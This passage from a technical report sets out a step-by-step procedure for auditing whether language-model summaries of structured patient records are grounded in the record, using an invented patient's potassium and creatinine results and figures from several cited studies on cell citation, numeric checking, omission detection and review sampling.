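Calculated values cause the opposite problem. "Creatinine rose by 40%" is correct, but 40 is not in the record, so the number gate would reject it along with the incorrect "14%". To tell them apart, a program would have to redo the calculation from the two readings.

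Neither system checks whether the record itself is correct. In 4 of the 82 reviewed cases, the record contained readings of C-peptide, a marker of how much insulin the body makes, that were too high to be physically possible. Cedar cited these readings accurately, and the program accepted the citations. A plausible range for each test, stored alongside its tolerance, would have flagged all four.

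## A grounding audit of one flattened record, step by step

Neither Cedar's check nor VERITYGATE's covers all five kinds of failure, so a full audit needs several checks. The procedure below combines parts of published systems, but nobody has validated it as a whole:

1. Give every cell an identifier and keep it when flattening the record.
2. Require the model to cite a cell for each claim.
3. Check that the cell exists and that its person, test, date, unit and value match the claim.
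4. Recompute differences and trends with a program.
5. Compare the summary with a list of facts that must appear.
6. Change a value in the record, rerun the model and see whether the summary follows.

The invented patient's record now includes the order for potassium chloride tablets, which a doctor later stopped. With identifiers, it looks like this:

```
Patient P1, results
id | date    | test       | value | unit
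q7 | 2 March | potassium  | 5.9   | mmol/L
k2 | 2 March | creatinine | 1.0   | mg/dL
m4 | 9 March | potassium  | 4.1   | mmol/L
t9 | 9 March | creatinine | 1.4   | mg/dL

Patient P1, drug orders
id | date       | drug                       | status
d3 | 3 February | potassium chloride tablets | stopped
```

Suppose a model summarises this record in six claims:

| | Claim | Cites | Failure | Caught by |
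|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL on 2 March. | k2 | None | – |
| 2 | Sodium was 138 mmol/L on 2 March. | s5 | A value that is not there | Step 3 |
| 3 | Potassium was 4.1 mmol/L on 2 March. | m4 | Misbinding | Step 3 |
| 4 | Potassium was 4.0 mmol/L on 9 March. | m4 | Replacement by parametric memory | Step 3; step 6 tests the cause |
| 5 | Creatinine rose from 1.0 to 1.4 mg/dL, or 14%. | k2, t9 | Wrong calculation | Step 4 |
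| 6 | A doctor ordered potassium chloride tablets on 3 February. | d3 | Omission | Step 5 |

Claim 6 is true, but it leaves out that the order was stopped, so a reader may assume the patient still takes the tablets.

### Identifiers that survive flattening

Each result has its own line, so the row identifier is enough to pick out a measurement. A citation to the drug order adds a column name to pick out one cell, as in "d3.status". The software keeps a list that links every identifier to a patient and an entry in the original database.

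Such links make it easy to trace a value to its source. In an example from *Beyond Linearization* (2026), the question was when the first departure took place. A model that read the table in LaTeX answered 3 January 2004, a date from the notes column, but the departure column had 27 February. The paper's own system, which stores each value with its row and column, answered correctly. One example doesn't prove that explicit links prevent such errors, but an auditor could see at once which column the wrong date came from.

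Row numbers make poor identifiers because they change when someone sorts the table. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* uses row identifiers that don't depend on row order and stay the same in every view of the table. An auditor can then shuffle the rows without breaking the citations.

Identifiers must also be unique to each patient. *GlucoAgent* (2026), which forecasts blood glucose, issues a reference for each successful calculation and rejects any reference it did not issue in that case. Each reference includes a code computed from the case, the program and its output, so nobody can reuse it for another case. The same design would stop a claim about one patient from citing another patient's potassium.

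This step requires little beyond longer prompts and some programming. Any software that reshapes the record has to keep the identifiers, and it has to label each average or total with the identifiers of all the values used to compute it.

### Can models cite the right cells?

*TraceBack* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the second step is feasible with the right system but unreliable with a plain request. People marked the cells that support each phrase of an answer in about 1,500 examples. The system picks the relevant columns, filters the rows, splits the question into smaller ones and finds cells for each. In the table below, the first number is precision, the share of cited cells that people had also marked. The second is recall, the share of marked cells that the method cited.

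| Method | ToTTo (Wikipedia) | FeTaQA (Wikipedia) | AIT-QA (airline reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a few examples | 15% / 10% | 27% / 18% | 2% / 4% |
| TraceBack with GPT-4o | 74% / 67% | 90% / 79% | 52% / 95% |
| TraceBack-Lite with Qwen2.5-7B | 74% / 40% | 75% / 42% | 74% / 81% |

More steps did not always help. When the researchers removed the step that narrows down the table, precision on the airline reports rose from 52% to 86%, and recall fell by only two points.

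With a plain request, GPT-4o cited columns in the Wikipedia tables with a precision above 90%, but its precision on rows was only 17% and 34%. It had to give row and column coordinates, so it may have found the right row and miscounted its number. An identifier printed beside the value would let the model copy the identifier instead of counting rows.

Models can cite the wrong cells even when a table's rows and columns are labelled. In *ViTaB-A*, Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026) labelled the rows and columns of HiTab tables so that models could cite cells as "B3" or "E7". They focused on four open models with about 4 billion parameters. When the tables were in Markdown, these models answered 55% of questions correctly on average but cited the right cells only 26% of the time. They cited the right row 72% of the time but the right column only 30% of the time, perhaps because they had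 to count separators to find the column. With JSON, they still answered 55% of questions correctly, but under 1% of their cell citations were right.

Both studies gave the model the correct answer and asked only where the evidence was, so their scores don't show whether a model can cite cells while it writes, or whether it used the cells it cites. Cedar did cite values as it made its predictions, and almost all of them passed its check, but its records were short and every field had a name, much like the invented record. Step 2 therefore looks practical for strong models reading short records, but not for small models reading nested tables. It also makes the output longer, and the software has to reject claims without a citation, including true ones.

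### Comparing each claim with its cell

The third step rejects claim 2 because the software never issued the identifier s5. If the model had cited k2 instead, the test name would not have matched. Claim 3 cites a real cell with the right value, but that row is dated 9 March. Claim 4 has the right test and date, but 4.0 differs from 4.1 by more than a copied value should.

All the fields have to match in the same row. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests systems that investigate health records, scores whether a cited record was retrieved and, separately, whether it supports the claim and has the right patient, hospital visit and time.

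This distinction still matters for current models. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 540 questions about company filings. It checked separately whether each number matched its source and whether it belonged to the right company, quantity, period, unit and scope.

| Model | Number matches the source | Number belongs to what the claim describes |
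|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% |

GPT-6 Astra reported that a group of investment firms held 256 shares in a company. That number was in the filings, but it was one member's holding, and the group held 2,854,645. Claude reported $542 as "$0.54 million" because it read a column of dollars as thousands. On questions about group totals, about 91% of the numbers matched their source, but fewer than half belonged to the group in the claim. Some of these errors probably occurred because the search missed some of the necessary pages.

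The check itself can be wrong. Zhu and colleagues' scoring program accepted 70.8% of Claude's claims on the second measure before they corrected it, and 93.8% of the same claims afterwards. A financial analyst then reviewed a sample and found that about 5% of the accepted claims were wrong and about 20% of the rejected ones were right. Since the program had accepted 90.6% of all claims, these figures imply that it missed more than a third of the errors the analyst would have found.

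Their program had to work out from prose what each number referred to. The invented record is easier to check because the model can list the test, date, unit and value with its citation. But VERITYGATE showed that the listed details can differ from the sentence beside them. The safest remedy is to have software write simple sentences directly from the cells. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) comes close to this by building claims from verified cell lookups and abstaining when no lookup supports a claim. Its catalogue of permitted claims for one table of country populations has 63 entries, which shows how much preparation the method needs.

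Once the rules exist, the comparison takes almost no computing time. Most of the work is listing synonyms for tests, converting units and debugging the program.

### Recomputing changes and trends

Both readings in claim 5 pass the third step. To check the percentage, a program takes the two cited values and calculates

$$\frac{1.4-1.0}{1.0}=0.40$$

The rise is 40%, so the program rejects 14%. The program should not require more precision than the record has. If the laboratory rounded both readings to one decimal place, the true rise could be anywhere from 29% to 53%.

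*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a similar check for scientific papers. Two models from different companies extract the numerical statements and record where each appears. Fixed Python functions then redo the arithmetic for eleven kinds of statement, including differences, ratios and column totals. A language model handles problems that the functions can't, and the final report marks that model's findings as not mechanically verified. An auditor of health records should likewise separate mechanically verified findings from those of a language model.

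Other systems let models write the calculation. *MM-ReportBench* (2026) has three models write database queries for each numerical claim and accepts the claim if at least two agree within 1%. This covers more kinds of claim, but it takes three model calls, and all three models may misunderstand the claim in the same way.

Even when a query is correct, the model can misreport its result. In *DataSTORM* (2026), a researcher checked 50 numerical claims against the queries they cited. None of the queries was clearly wrong, but 10% of the numbers did not reflect the results. *VeriGraph* (2026) links each claim to the calculation that produced its number, which makes such errors easier to find.

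The program must also check direction. In the study of company filings, 20 of 350 otherwise matching statements about a change gave the wrong direction, such as a rise instead of a fall. Code should also find when a value first dropped below a threshold, because Nguyen and colleagues identify "lower than" questions as a particular weakness of models.

Arithmetic can't verify a causal claim. In "Potassium fell because a doctor stopped the tablets", the record shows both the fall and the stopped order, but nothing in it links them. The scoring rules in *LOOMSUM* (2026), a system that summarises text and tables, require evidence for the link as well as for each part. A doctor should judge such a claim about the invented patient.

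### Finding what the summary left out

Claim 6 passes the first four steps because everything in it is true. To catch the omission, someone has to decide in advance what a summary must contain. For this patient, a hospital might require the latest result of each test, every result outside its normal range, and the status of every drug order.

A program that compares the summary with this list finds three missing facts. Two are the potassium readings of 5.9 on 2 March and 4.1 on 9 March, which correcting claims 3 and 4 would restore to the summary. The third is the stopped order, which none of the earlier steps would have caught. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) would call this a pertinent omission, meaning one that could change a decision about the patient's care.

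Asking a model whether anything is missing works poorly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed known facts from notes about medical consultations and measured how often eight designs of model judge scored the damaged note below the complete one. The rate was 50 to 63% for omissions, where 50% is chance, compared with 79 to 94% for added or altered facts.

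A model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 25% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another, which did everything in one call, caught 37% with 6.2% false alarms. Both usually failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. The facts in a structured record are already separate, so the model doesn't need to list them, but someone still has to choose the important ones.

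Software can learn that choice from old summaries. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include in a summary. A language model then checks whether a new summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences, which takes 18 to 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten warnings for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 warnings per summary, and both confirmed 2.8.

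The study did not measure how many omissions the system missed. An average admission also had more than 200 sentences that counted as relevant, so 100 sentences could not cover them all. The model may also learn doctors' own omissions. Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes written by clinicians against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. For drug orders and test results, a short list written by doctors seems safer and takes almost no effort to apply.

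### Changing a value and running the model again

The first five steps cannot show that the model used the record, and the model could have guessed claim 1 correctly. To test this, the auditor changes k2 in the record from 1.0 to 1.2 and runs the model again. Claim 1 should now give 1.2, and the correct rise in claim 5 becomes 17%. If claim 1 still gives 1.0, the model did not take the value from the record.

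Changing m4 from 4.1 to 4.7 tests two claims. If claim 4 still gives 4.0, parametric memory is the likely source. If claim 3 now gives 4.7 for 2 March, the auditor has confirmed that its value came from the wrong row.

The altered record has to remain consistent. Wang and Liu replaced values in their football database only with valid alternatives, and they changed related fields together, such as a country's name and code. In a health record, if a value of 5.9 labeled "high" were replaced with a normal value, the label would have to change too. Masking a value is simpler, but a model may infer something from the gap.

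This is the most expensive step, since every change requires another run. One run of Cedar costs about $0.10 per patient. Palacios and colleagues tested the effect of 3,096 cited values in 110 predictions, which would cost about $310 at that price. The auditor may also have to repeat each run, because some tools don't let users set the temperature. This step therefore makes sense for a sample of summaries and after every change of model or prompt.

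### Where internal signals could help

Attention weights and hidden states could help an auditor choose which outputs to review first and where to look in a large table. Anvekar and colleagues tested INSEQ, a method that ranks cells by attention and by how strongly each affects the output. On the airline tables, it found 97% of the relevant cells, but only 19% of the cells it picked were relevant. A reviewer could use such a list as a starting point, but not as a set of citations.

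INSEQ requires access to the model's weights, so the researchers ran it on an open Qwen model instead of GPT-4o. A hospital that uses a commercial model through an online service usually lacks this access. It could run an open model on the same record, but the signals would describe how the open model processes the record, not how the commercial model that wrote the summary did.

A model's stated probability is easier to obtain. When Palacios and colleagues set aside the 40% of type 2 diabetes cases in which Cedar was least confident, AUROC rose from 0.767 to 0.825. People could review the uncertain cases, but confident predictions can also be wrong.

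Internal signals cannot replace checking the answer against the data, because a model may attend strongly to the 4.1 and give it high confidence while pairing it with the wrong date. Looking up the cell shows in a fraction of a second whether the value and date match, whereas the detector built on SSR and SAS missed about half of the hallucinations.

### How many claims to check

The automatic checks can run on every summary, but people also need to compare a random sample of claims with the records to find what the checks miss. The sample must be random because flagged claims contain more errors than usual.

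Suppose reviewers check 300 independent claims and find no errors. If the true error rate were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting it to 5% gives the highest error rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01$$

The reviewers can therefore conclude that the error rate is probably below about 1%, but not that it is zero. A single error in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Smaller samples give less precise estimates. Five errors in 50 claims, as in *DataSTORM*, are compatible with an error rate from about 4% to 21%, even if the claims are independent.

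Claims about one patient are not independent, because a single wrong unit or misread date can affect all of them. If 300 claims come from 50 patients with six claims each, the effective number of independent claims is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{300}{1+(6-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how strongly errors cluster within a patient. With $\rho=0.2$, the sample is worth 150 claims and the limit doubles to 2%. If all six claims about a patient are always right or wrong together, it is worth only 50 claims and the limit is almost 6%. Gupta allows for such clustering by treating each explanation, rather than each claim, as the unit of analysis.

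The simplest solution is to check one random claim from each of 300 patients. Even these claims can share an error if the same software mislabels a unit in every record, so the sample should include every laboratory and software version in use.
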